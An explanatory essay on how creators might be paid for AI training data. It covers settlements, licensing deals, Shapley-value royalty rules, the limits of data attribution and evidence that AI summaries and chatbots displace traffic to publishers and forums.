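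If the novelist's book is on the list, she gets $1,564 for its piracy, less than the $2,500 she would have received for a licence on HarperCollins's terms. She could have opted out and sued for more, as about a hundred authors and publishers have done, but she might have got nothing.

She may also have to wait. Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027, and lawyers planned to distribute about 70% of the money first and the rest later. By early September 2026 there were three appeals, two of them from law firms that want a share of the fees. The third is from an author who objects to the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books, and it could delay everyone's payments.

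### What developers pay for licences

Most of what is known about licensing comes from announcements and company filings. Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly disclosed data deals, of which 26 were for news, 16 for images, 15 for academic material and 14 for content that users had posted. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73 deals, and only 16 of the 73 had a published price.

Fifteen of those 16 deals, together worth at least $677.3 million, had no terms for sharing revenue with the people who created the material. Six of the 73 deals did share revenue, but only one of them had a published figure, the $2,500 a book that HarperCollins's authors receive. Jia and colleagues conclude that most of the value goes to data holders and that the royalties known to reach creators round to zero.

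That conclusion fits the evidence, but the evidence is thin. The terms of 57 deals are secret, and some of those deals may include payments to creators. The sample also leans towards large American and English-language deals. Creators who receive no share are not all in the same position either. A News Corp journalist has already been paid a salary for writing the articles that the company licenses, whereas a Reddit user has been paid nothing.

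The deals with known prices vary enormously. These come from the list that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compiled:

| Material | Seller | Buyer | Reported price | Creators' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News archive and current articles | News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years | None |
| Magazine archives | Dotdash Meredith | OpenAI | At least $16 million a year | None |
| Scientific publications | Wiley | Anthropic, Amazon and Perplexity | $23 million | None |
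| Non-fiction books | HarperCollins | Microsoft | $5,000 a title | Half |
| Stock images | Freepik | Unnamed developers | 2 to 4 cents an image | None |
| Unpublished video | Individual video makers | OpenAI and Meta | $1 to $4 a minute | Paid directly |

News Corp receives part of its payment as credit for OpenAI's services. The credit also benefits OpenAI, because leaving becomes expensive for News Corp once it has built those services into its own products.

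Nobody bargains for the people who post on Reddit, but collective bargaining seems to help other creators. The French newspaper Le Monde, for example, gives its journalists 25% of its AI revenue, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to pressure from the journalists' union.

Developers increasingly pay for live access, which lets a model look up an article while answering a question. Rob Kelly, who runs the publication Media & the Machine, has recorded 99 licensing deals. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), he says the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, while training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50%. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so the shift may be smaller than it sounds.

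The shift makes commercial sense, though. A developer that has trained on last year's articles has little need to buy them again, but it needs current articles to answer questions about events such as this morning's election result. A publisher can sell new articles every day and withhold them whenever the developer stops paying. A court ruling that training is fair use would leave that business largely intact, because it wouldn't require newspapers to let anyone through their paywalls.

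Live access can also bring in customers. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, has a deal with OpenAI that lets someone who asks ChatGPT for a plumber request a quote through Yelp. Kelly expects the New York Times to settle with OpenAI on similar terms and sell subscriptions inside answers. But as far as Kelly knows, publishers that signed up with ProRata, a company that promises them a share of AI revenue, haven't received any money yet.

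### Why developers pay for some data and not for the rest

To get paid for data, an owner usually has to be able to withhold it, and the buyer must have no cheap substitute. Freepik can withhold its pictures, but there are so many similar ones elsewhere that it sold 200 million for about $6 million. Tempus, a health technology company, licensed anonymised patient and genetic data for $200 million over three years. Hospital records are confidential, so a developer can't find them with a crawler.

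A person who posts on a forum has nothing to withhold, but the forum's owner can block crawlers, threaten to sue companies that ignore the block, and offer the whole archive through a reliable feed that adds new posts as they appear. Google pays Reddit for this kind of access, although anyone with a browser can read most of the posts.

Small sellers face a further problem even when their data is scarce. A developer can't judge data without examining it, and could copy it in the process. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox. A large publisher with a reputation and a legal department can get round it with a contract, but for a single writer selling a few thousand words, the negotiation would probably cost more than the data is worth.

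Commissioned work avoids most of these difficulties because the data doesn't exist until the developer agrees to pay. Suppose a developer wants an experienced structural engineer to write a worked solution to a difficult problem. The engineer charges $100 an hour and takes four hours, and the firm that found her adds 30%, so the developer pays $520 for one example. If she had already posted the same solution on a forum, the developer would have paid nothing.

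Developers spend heavily on work of this kind. Mercor, which finds specialists for them, had revenue of about $450 million a year in 2025. That is nine times what OpenAI pays News Corp each year. It is also two-thirds of the total for the 15 deals with known prices in Jia and colleagues' sample, some of which run for several years. Mercor keeps part of this revenue, but the specialists are among the few people who reliably earn money by supplying training data.

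Experts' work is also unusually useful per word. Pre-training needs enormous quantities of ordinary text, so one more page makes little difference. Post-training uses far less material, but it has to be accurate and suited to a particular task. A developer can therefore pay well for a few thousand expert solutions and still pay nothing for most of the trillions of words used in pre-training.

### What it would cost to have the data written

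Another way to value the unpaid text is to estimate what a developer would have spent hiring people to write all of it. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel (2025) did this for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They estimated that, even at deliberately very low wages, producing the training data would have cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as training the models.

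The basic arithmetic is simple:

cost = number of words / words written per hour × hourly wage

OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-6 Astra on at least 10 trillion tokens, or about 7.5 trillion words. At 1,000 words an hour, writing them would take 7.5 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for nearly four million people. Paying the writers $4 an hour would cost $30 billion, about 60 times what OpenAI spent on all its final training runs in 2024. Paying them $15 an hour would cost $112.5 billion. The cost changes in proportion to the wage, but it would be high at any plausible one.

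An estimate based on typing speed can badly misjudge individual works because it leaves out research, revision and talent. At 1,000 words an hour and $4 an hour, the novelist's 90,000 words cost $360, or 90 hours' pay, although she spent three years on them. The forum writer's 10,000 words cost $40, or 10 hours' pay, which is probably closer to the time he spent.

Even an accurate production cost would not be a market price. Refusing a licence would not give the novelist back the three years she spent writing her book. If the alternative is nothing, she gains from accepting $500, however much the book cost her to write. After selling a licence, she can still sell the book to readers and license it to other developers. A buyer cares how much the book would improve its model and whether another book would do instead.

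Many contributors wrote for some other reward, and some have already received it. Newspapers sold their articles to readers, companies wrote instruction manuals to sell appliances, and forum writers enjoyed helping strangers. A developer that had to pay for every word in advance would have commissioned much less text than the web contains and chosen it more carefully, avoiding the web's repetition and old arguments.

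Actual licence fees are also a poor guide to the value of the whole collection. At $5,000 for a book of 120,000 tokens, 10 trillion tokens would cost $417 billion, nearly 14 times the $30 billion cost of having them written at $4 an hour. Microsoft could pay HarperCollins's price because it was buying a limited number of books. No developer could pay that rate for everything it uses, and if the law required developers to do so, they would train on less data.

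Production cost matters more for work that nobody has written yet. The structural engineer won't start unless the fee covers her time, so a developer that wants new expert material has to pay at least what it costs to produce. Kandpal and Raffel's figure is best read as an estimate of how much labour developers have been able to use without paying. It doesn't measure how much any one person's share of that labour improved a model.

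## What one person's data is worth to a model

Without any human writing, a developer would have no model to sell. Without one particular novel, it would have almost exactly the same model. Arguments about what contributors deserve often start from one of these facts and ignore the other. With v(S) for the quality of a model trained on the work of a group of people S, N for all the contributors and n for their number:

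total contribution = v(N) − v(nobody)

average contribution = total contribution / n

marginal contribution of one person = v(N) − v(N without that person)

The marginal contribution is how much worse the model would be without one person's data, all other data remaining.

### Indispensable together, negligible alone

Suppose a model's score on a test rises by 10 points each time the number of writers in its training data grows tenfold:

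score = 10 × log₁₀(n)

A model trained on one writer's data scores 0, no better than an untrained model, while a model trained on data from a million writers scores 60, an average of 0.00006 points per writer. But if one of the million withdraws, the score falls by only 0.0000043 points, about a fourteenth of the average. Added up across all the writers, these marginal contributions come to 4.3 points, so a developer that paid each writer by this measure would be paying for only 7% of the 60 points.

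If the writers left one after another, the model would lose 10 points over the first 900,000 departures and 50 over the last 100,000. Losing any one writer matters little only as long as most of the others stay. Real models also tend to improve less with each additional text, because so much of it repeats what is already in the training data. For example, hundreds of people have explained online how to bleed a radiator, and a model needs only some of those explanations.

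In a court brief in Kadrey v. Meta, Meta (2025) described one book's contribution to a model's performance as "infinitesimally small and negligible". It concluded that the authors' books were worth too little as training data for a licensing market to form. *Meta AI Books* (2025), a blog post that repeats press coverage of the case, quotes an expert for Meta who found that a single book changed the model's test scores by less than 0.06%, no different from noise.

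That figure mostly shows how imprecise the test was. With noise of 0.06%, the test could not distinguish a contribution of one part in 100,000 from zero, yet 100,000 contributions of that size would add up to the whole model.

Meta's staff valued books highly as a group. Judge Chhabria's ruling in the case, *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), describes books as "especially valuable training data" because they are long, consistent and generally well written. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Spread over 500,000 books, that would have been $200 each.

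Meta also pointed to the cost of negotiating with hundreds of thousands of authors separately. If negotiating a contract costs $500, a developer won't license a book that is worth $200 to it, even though half a million such books are together worth $100 million. In that case, the lack of offers is due as much to the cost of negotiating as to the value of the books.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that the value of data also depends on what the buyer already has and what it wants to do with the data. The forum writer's fifty answers would add almost nothing to a model already trained on thousands of similar ones, but they could add a good deal to a model trained on none.

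### The Shapley value

Marginal contribution gives odd results when two people supply the same data. Suppose A and B hold identical collections of repair guides, worth 6 to a developer, and C holds recipes worth 4. A second copy of the guides adds nothing, so the three collections together are worth 10. If either A or B withdrew, the developer would still have the other's copy. The marginal contributions are therefore 0 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C, which leaves 6 of the 10 unassigned.

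The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, pays each party its average added value over every order in which the parties could join. Three parties can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
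| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The shares are 3, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions at once. The shares must add up to the total value, parties who add the same value must receive the same share, and a party who never adds anything must receive nothing. If the value comes from two separate activities, each party's share must also equal the sum of its shares from the two.

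A developer does not have to pay A and B 3 each. If A asks for 3, the developer can go to B, who would rather sell for 2 than get nothing, and A would then do better to ask for 1. When A and B sell separately, the price can fall almost to zero.

If A and B agree to sell only together, the developer has data worth 10 with them and 4 without them, so they can charge a combined total of up to 6. At any higher price, the developer would do better to use C's recipes alone. A and B's data is no more useful than before, but the developer can no longer refuse one of them and get the guides from the other.

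### A royalty rule for generated work

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, applied the Shapley value to images and text that a model generates. Their measure of usefulness is how likely a model trained on only some of the data would be to produce the same output. With p(S) for that probability when the developer adds the data of group S, and p(0) for the probability with public-domain data alone:

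usefulness of S = log [p(S) / p(0)]

Suppose a customer pays $1 for an image, and the developer has trained its model on public-domain pictures and the work of two painters, P and Q. Using logarithms to base 10 and invented probabilities:

| Training data | Chance of producing the same image | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Public domain only | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Public domain and P | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
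| Public domain and Q | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Public domain, P and Q | 1 in 10 | 5 |

P adds 3 by joining before Q and 4 by joining after, an average of 3.5. Q adds 1 or 2, an average of 1.5. P therefore receives 70% of whatever the developer sets aside for the painters, and Q receives 30%. If the developer sets aside 20 cents, P gets 14 cents and Q gets 6.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and on logos from Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google. They took an image model, trained it further on every combination of the four artists or brands, and calculated each one's share. For a picture in the style of one artist, that artist's share was the highest. They also tested the rule on a language model with 410 million parameters, using five collections of text. When the output was a medical abstract, two collections of medical writing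 scored highest, while the proceedings of the European Parliament, much of them in languages other than English, had a negative value.

These results show that the rule can pick out the source a person would expect, but not that it gets the amounts right, because nobody knows the correct amounts. The image model, Stable Diffusion, had already trained on a huge collection of pictures from the web, which very likely included works by all four painters. The tests measured only what the additional training contributed, so the people whose pictures went into the original model had no share.

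The rule also works poorly for outputs that owe little to anyone in the scheme. When Wang and colleagues asked for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, the four brands in the scheme received nearly equal shares. They consider this correct, since none of the four was more relevant than the others. But the rule divides the whole payment in proportion to relative usefulness, so four companies that contributed almost nothing to a logo would still split the money for it.

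Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest contributor could increase its share by copying its own data. If A registers its repair guides a second time under another name, the developer appears to have three suppliers of the same guides, each with a Shapley value of 2. A then collects 4 and B's share falls from 3 to 2, although A has supplied no new data.

The developer's share is harder to settle. Wang and colleagues suggest counting the developer as another party, without whom the data is worth nothing. In the example with A, B and C, the developer would get 6, C would get 2, and A and B would get 1 each. The developer's share was also much larger than any contributor's in their experiments. This method treats the developer as irreplaceable. If two equally capable developers could each have trained the model, their combined share would fall to about 4.3 and the contributors would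 get the other 5.7.

Cost limits the rule even more. With n contributors there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of their data, and an exact calculation needs a model for each. Four artists require 16 models, but 20 would require more than a million, which would cost over $1 billion at $1,000 for each round of additional training. Wang and colleagues think the method would work best with a handful of large owners. They expect a very small source's share to be minimal and possibly indistinguishable from random variation in training.

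A developer could save money by testing a random sample of combinations and outputs, or by using a faster approximation. *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems* (Farchy and Blain, 2025), a report to the French culture ministry's copyright council, reviews such shortcuts, including one cheap enough to use on a large scale. In a test on music, that method's results had a correlation of only about 30% with those from retraining. Farchy and Blain consider the Shapley value ideal in theory but too expensive in practice.

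### Tracing an answer back to its sources

Researchers have other ways to estimate how a piece of training data affected a model without retraining it. One of the most exact, MAGIC, works backwards through every adjustment that training made to the model's parameters. In November 2026, *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues) checked MAGIC's estimates against actual retraining.

The researchers trained small models of 86 million and 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and artificial arithmetic problems, then tested them on a kind of two-step problem that was missing from the training data. They used MAGIC to score every block of 512 tokens by how much it had helped or harmed the model on the test. They then removed groups of blocks, retrained the model and compared the actual changes in its error with MAGIC's predictions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions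 ranked the changes perfectly, and 0 would be no better than guessing.

Over a full training run of the smaller model, the calculation failed to produce a usable score for 44.7% of the blocks. After this was fixed, the correlation was 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, too low to distinguish from chance. Over stretches of 100 training steps in the larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. MAGIC can therefore be very accurate about a brief period of training, but payment for a contributor's work would have to reflect the whole run.

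Lee and colleagues also found that the ranking of individual blocks changed almost completely when they repeated the training with different random numbers or settings. The correlation between the rankings was never above 0.09. If commercial models behave the same way, one of the forum writer's answers could rank among the most helpful texts in one training run and be unremarkable in the next, so a royalty based on these scores would depend partly on chance.

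Results for whole categories of text were more stable. When the researchers removed worked examples of arithmetic, the model solved none of the 200 test problems. When they removed the same amount of randomly chosen text, it solved 148. Removing arithmetic written as computer code left it only slightly below that, with 139 solved. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so they probably seemed more important than they would be elsewhere. Even so, the experiment suggests that a developer could measure the value of a large category of work much more reliably than one person's contribution to it.

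Commercial models are far larger, but size is becoming less of an obstacle to the calculation itself. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs several tracing methods on models with 110 billion parameters, using only four chips. Checking the results remains expensive because the only sure test is to retrain the model without the data.

Longer and more complicated training probably also makes the estimates worse. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) reports that the error in a related group of methods depends on the length of the training run and the size of each adjustment. According to *DebugLM* (2026), tracing becomes unstable when a model goes through several stages of training with different data and goals, as commercial models do.

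Another approach, which takes less computation, is to search the training data for passages that resemble the answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that does this because estimating the effect of removing a passage is intractable at its scale. But resemblance is weak evidence of influence. If another website copied the forum writer's explanation and reworded it slightly, the search might find the copy and miss the original. Farchy and Blain note that in tests on images, similarity methods credited many pictures that hadn't contributed to the output.

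Researchers have also described a way to mark images with an invisible watermark before training and then look for the mark in what the model generates. Finding the mark is better evidence that the images influenced the model than resemblance is, but the method is still experimental and can't help people whose work has already been used to train a model.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) try to trace a model's answer back to the training texts that influenced it. They adjust the finished model slightly towards the answer and then away from it, and see which training texts it becomes better or worse at predicting. Their method did better than earlier ones in their tests, but they still call identifying the data that most influenced an output a "fundamental open problem".

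### What a tenth of revenue would come to

A developer could avoid measuring individual contributions by setting aside part of its revenue and splitting it according to a simple rule. By Zitron's figures, a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be $1.31 billion. Split equally, that is about $2,600 per book for 500,000 books, or $1.31 per person for a billion people who have written something on the web.

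Both head counts are illustrative. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many books it has used, and nobody knows how many people wrote the web pages. The choice of a tenth is equally arbitrary. Even so, the calculation shows how much depends on the method of division:

| How the $1.31 billion is divided | The novelist, with one book | The forum writer, with fifty answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among 500,000 books | $2,600 | Nothing |
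| Equally among a billion web writers | Nothing | $1.31 |
| By length, over 10 trillion tokens | $16 | $1.70 |

The last row uses the minimum amount of text that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, so the true payments by length would probably be lower. The novelist gets about 160 times as much if books have their own fund as she does if every token earns the same. The two methods that include the forum writer give him nearly the same amount.

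These payments are for one year and would grow with sales. At OpenAI's rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of revenue would be $4 billion a year, which is $8,000 a book or $4 a web writer. Even at $4 each, the cost of finding and paying a billion web writers could use up much of the money.

### Does a tiny contribution mean that nothing is owed?

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 100,000 votes. The result would have been the same if any one voter had stayed home, so each voter's marginal contribution was zero, although together they decided the outcome. An official who threw away one ballot for that reason could throw away all the others, one by one, for the same reason. But nobody pays voters, so the comparison is better support for a right to be counted than for a right to be paid.

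A small shareholding is a closer comparison. Someone who bought one Anthropic share at $83 supplied less than a billionth of the $119.5 billion that investors paid in the November 2026 sales. Anthropic could have trained the same models without her money, but if it ever pays a dividend of $1 a share, it will still owe her $1. By length, the novelist's book could be a larger fraction of GPT-6 Astra's training text than the shareholder's $83 was of the money investors paid.

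A small stake reduces a shareholder's dividend but doesn't cancel her right to it, because that right comes from the terms on which she bought the share. People who contribute data usually have no such terms, so the comparison can't show that developers owe them a dividend. It does show that a contributor's negligible effect on the result isn't, by itself, a reason to pay nothing.

A claim to payment for training data needs a basis such as a legal right, an agreement, a loss or a principle of fairness. The great value of all the data together does not prove that developers owe something to everyone who supplied it. For example, models also learn from books whose copyright expired long ago, and few people think developers owe royalties to the writers' descendants.

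Marginal worth is still relevant to how much a developer should pay. Buyers of most goods pay about what one more unit is worth to them, which is why bread is cheap although people can't live without food. A developer could reasonably argue that it should pay for books the same way. But if the novelist and others like her can't cover their costs and stop writing, the developer loses all their future work, which is worth much more than the sum of their marginal contributions.

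## What contributors lose when a model competes with them

A developer can profit from someone's work without making that person poorer. If a chemistry textbook went out of print in 1998, its author has no sales to lose when a developer trains on it, however much it improves the model's chemistry. People can also lose income to a model that gained nothing from their work. An illustrator who has never put a picture online may still lose clients to an image model.

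Displacement is the loss of a contributor's own sales, readers or commissions to a model's output. The contributor is usually worse off by less than the income that disappears:

net loss = lost income − costs saved − earnings from the time freed

If an illustrator whose pictures are in the training data loses ten $300 commissions, saves $200 on materials and earns $1,000 teaching in the time she gains, she is $1,800 worse off. She might also use an image model to finish her remaining commissions faster, which would reduce the loss further.

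### Visits to news sites and reference works

The best measurements of displacement concern AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above many of its search results. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 1,065 Americans in January and February 2026. A browser extension left Google unchanged for one group. It removed the Overviews for another group and moved the other results up so that the page looked normal.

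On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it clicked on ordinary results 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people who didn't. The difference is 38%, which Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, so the Overview is very likely the cause. People who saw Overviews didn't search more often, rate their searches as more useful or spend longer on the sites they visited.

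Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches. If people click an average of 0.61 times per search without an overview, clicks across all searches fall by about 16%. The two-week experiment covered only desktop computers, and its participants came from a website that pays people to take part in research, so the effect on the wider public could be larger or smaller.

Observational data point the same way but are weaker evidence. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users clicked a result on 15% of pages without an AI Overview and 8% of pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview 1% of the time. But Google decides which searches get an Overview, and people might have clicked less on those searches anyway.

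Google made Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France until at least 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this gap to compare about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions. By the end of 2024, search engine visits to the English versions had fallen by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones, a loss of about 100 million visits a month. An older estimate of about 15% still circulates.

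Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole effect fell on American readers, their visits from search dropped by about 13%. Part of the fall could have another cause, such as ChatGPT spreading faster among English speakers. The result holds if other causes shifted English traffic relative to German traffic by up to 40% of the largest such shift before the launch. When the comparison is with French traffic, the limit is 35%. Larger shifts could overturn the result.

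Wikipedia carries no advertising, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that the same number of visits would be worth $11 million to $37 million a year to a site that did. Most figures for commercial publishers come from the publishers themselves. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey in which the median publisher's visits from Google were 10% lower over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. The music site Stereogum said it lost 70% of its advertising revenue because of AI Overviews.

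Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review. AI summaries can't account for the whole drop in traffic, because Google launched AI Overviews two years into that period and also changed how it ranks pages in August 2024.

Some sites may even gain. Zhang, Cui and Zhang found that Overviews raised the number of comments in Reddit communities by 12%, probably because Overviews often link to Reddit.

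All these results are better evidence about search than about training. Google's system looks up and summarises web pages when someone searches, so a newspaper could lose the same visits even if no developer had ever trained on its archive.

### Posting on forums

Early studies of forums found large losses in activity. One group of researchers estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by 25% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and another group estimated 14%. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) review both estimates in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* and argue that activity trends on different forums were already diverging fast enough to produce such figures without AI.

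Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice on subjects such as law and computer faults with 90 hobby communities on topics such as knitting. They measured the change in posts between the six months from December 2022 and the same months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the margin of error excludes a fall of more than 3.4%. They then repeated the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found false effects as large as the published ones.

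Posts did fall in communities where people ask questions out of curiosity. They dropped by 18.3% relative to the hobby groups, but they had already been falling by about 18% a year. Ibrahim and Zaki also used software that detects AI-written text to check whether machine-written posts were hiding a loss of human ones. The share of such posts had increased by only 2–3 percentage points more in the advice communities, too little to hide even the smallest fall that earlier researchers had reported for Reddit.

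The main comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots. Ibrahim and Zaki calculate that their design can reliably detect only declines of about 14% or more, so the 3.4% limit depends partly on the estimate being positive.

Chatbots are also more likely to hurt Stack Overflow than Reddit, because they are good at programming. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) examines Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025. The fall in easy questions was almost entirely in topics on which the site already had plenty of material, while difficult questions increased. This pattern would be expected if programmers were asking chatbots the questions that chatbots had learned to answer from the site. But earlier users had already asked most of the easy questions in those topics, which could also explain the fall.

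In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) followed individual Stack Overflow users for a year before and after ChatGPT's release. People who had mainly asked questions asked fewer and answered more, and their answers became more like ChatGPT's. People who had mainly answered questions answered fewer.

Part of this may be a statistical effect, because Kim and colleagues sorted users by their activity in the year before the release. Even without the release, someone who happened to ask unusually many questions that year would probably have asked fewer the next, and some people in every group would have left the site.

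The forum writer has no income to lose. If people take their questions to a chatbot, he loses the chance to help them and be thanked for it.

Losses in illustration, translation and books are harder to measure than declines in clicks or posts. Commissions are private, and illustrators rarely learn why a client didn't hire them. A novelist's sales can halve between two books for reasons unrelated to AI. The writers who sued Meta lost in 2025 largely because they had too little evidence of an effect on sales. The results for search and forums can't fill that gap, because someone looking up the boiling point of ethanol has different needs from someone who wants a particular novelist's next book.

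### Whose data caused the loss?

Even if a novelist could prove that a chatbot had cost her sales, she would have trouble attributing the loss to the use of her own book. If the developer had left it out of the training data, the chatbot would write almost equally good fiction and take almost as many of her readers. The training data as a whole may cost her many sales, but her own book's share of that loss is close to zero, like its marginal contribution to the model.

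In an invented example, 10,000 novelists each lose $1,000 a year to a model:

| Books left out of the training data | Each novelist's loss | Reduction in the combined loss of those left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | None |
| One novelist's | $999.99 | 1 cent |
| 1,000 novelists' | $990 | $10,000 |
| All 10,000 novelists' | $300 | $7 million |

A novelist who claims only for the sales she lost because the model trained on her own book would get one cent. All 10,000 novelists together could claim $7 million. They could not claim the full $10 million loss, because without their books the model could still learn to write passable stories from old novels, film reviews and the rest of its training data. A group of 1,000 would get far less than a tenth of the $7 million, because the model could learn nearly as much from the other 9,000 books.

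A group claim therefore depends heavily on who belongs to the group. The illustrator who kept her pictures offline, for example, loses as much as her colleagues whose work the developer copied. A fund that paid for displacement would have to include her, while one that paid for the use of data would leave her out.

A contributor has a stronger individual claim when the output depends on that one person's work. If a chatbot reproduces a chapter of a novel or writes a sequel with the same characters, leaving the novel and everything written about it out of the training data would probably have prevented that.

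Publishers face the same problem in search. If a publisher withdraws its pages from AI Overviews, Google can still write the Overview from a competitor's pages. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the publisher is unlikely to get its lost visits back.

### How lower returns could worsen the training data

Displacement can eventually hurt developers too. If contributors earn less, some will produce less or put their work behind a paywall, and later models will have poorer material to learn from.

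Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, model the relationship between many creators and a single developer. Each creator's work is an imperfect answer to a user's question. Its error has two parts:

error = ε + β × η

The first part, ε, is the creator's own error, which shrinks as she puts in more effort. The second part, η, is an error that creators share, such as a common prejudice or a tired convention. β measures how closely she follows that shared error, and it is near zero for an original creator.

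The developer pays p per unit of effort h, and effort becomes more expensive the more of it she puts in:

creator's gain = p × h − (c / 2) × h²

Her best choice is h = p / c. If the developer pays nothing, she makes no effort at all.

Full property rights don't solve the problem, because a single buyer has a reason to pay too little. Suppose c is 1 and each unit of an original creator's effort earns the developer 10. At a price of p she supplies p units, so the developer's profit is (10 − p) × p, which is highest at a price of 5. She then supplies 5 units, which cost her 12.5, and together they gain 50 − 12.5 = 37.5. At a price of 10 she would supply 10 units and the total gain would be 50, but the developer would make no profit.

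Original creators therefore put in about half the ideal effort, while creators in a large market where everyone follows the same conventions put in about 79%. The conventional creators' work mostly repeats what others supply, so their ideal effort is already low and a low price discourages less of it. Dai and colleagues call this difference an "originality penalty", which doesn't mean that the developer pays original creators less per unit.

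They also describe a longer-term danger. When a model is good, more people use it to help them write, and their work becomes more alike. The shared error then becomes harder to filter out, and the next model gets worse even though it trains on new human work.

The creators in this model can't sell directly to consumers. Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026) acknowledged this in an earlier draft of *Market Design for AI*, and the later version's formula still leaves out income from such sales. A novelist whom developers don't pay will keep writing as long as enough people buy her books. The model's prediction that creators will make no effort applies to her only if AI also takes her readers and she has no other reason to write. Competition between developers could also push the price above 5.

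### When withdrawal matters

The sources most at risk of disappearing are those that barely cover their costs. A government agency that publishes statistics as the law requires won't stop because an AI developer doesn't pay, and neither will a professor who publishes papers to advance her career.

A specialist website about boiler repairs might earn $50,000 a year from advertising and cost $45,000 to run. If it lost 16% of its visits and its revenue fell in proportion, it would earn $42,000 and have to close, charge readers or find another source of income. A large newspaper with many subscribers could survive the same percentage loss of visits.

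Under one proposal in American legal scholarship, the law should step in only if the material is valuable for training, its producer is likely to withdraw it if unpaid, and ordinary bargaining has failed. The boiler site could meet all three conditions if few other sites cover the same faults and negotiating a licence costs more than the licence is worth. The forum writer's answers would probably not meet the second condition, because he never expected payment.

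These conditions make sense if the aim is to keep useful material available, but they don't settle whether developers owe anything to people who would have kept contributing anyway. It is also hard to predict who will withdraw, and a site that expects to be paid if it is at risk of closing has a reason to threaten to close.

### What contributors have done so far

The evidence that news publishers have restricted access to their work is clearer than the evidence that they have produced less of it. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about 75% of 30 leading newspaper sites had disallowed at least one of OpenAI's crawlers, mostly from mid-2023 onwards. Among the 500 largest news sites, the share was below 60%.

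Blocking AI crawlers may have reduced newspapers' readership. Within six weeks, visits fell by about 7% relative to sites that hadn't blocked crawlers. Visits fell by a similar amount in a panel of human users, so the drop probably wasn't only lost crawler traffic, but the panel was too small to rule out that blocking had no effect on human visits. Zhao and Berman suggest that visits fell because chatbots mentioned these newspapers less often. That would be a surprisingly large effect for 2023, when chatbots sent publishers little traffic. After about 20 weeks the fall was no longer statistically significant, and some publishers removed their blocks in 2024.

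Zhao and Berman found no fall in editorial hiring. Newspapers did not publish more text, but they added interactive features, which a chatbot can't easily reproduce. Their main analysis stops in May 2024, when Google launched AI Overviews, so it leaves out the period in which publishers reported their worst losses.

This and the steady number of posts on Reddit suggest that a general collapse in new writing had not begun by then. The clearest sign of withdrawal is that Stack Overflow's regular contributors posted fewer answers, though this may have other causes.

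### Can developers replace what they lose?

Machine-generated data can fill some gaps. A model can write thousands of programming exercises, and a computer can run the solutions to see which ones work. Generated text is less useful when it is hard to check, and a model that repeatedly trains on its own output gets worse, an effect known as model collapse. Information about new problems, such as a new boiler that leaks at a particular joint, still has to come from someone who reports them.

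AI developers can also pay people to write what they need. Stack Overflow's users posted about 1.24 million answers a year in the two years that Kim and colleagues studied. If each answer took half an hour, replacing them would cost about $81 million a year at the rate in the structural engineer's example, $100 an hour plus a 30% commission. That is about 0.2% of Anthropic's annual spending on computing at its third-quarter rate.

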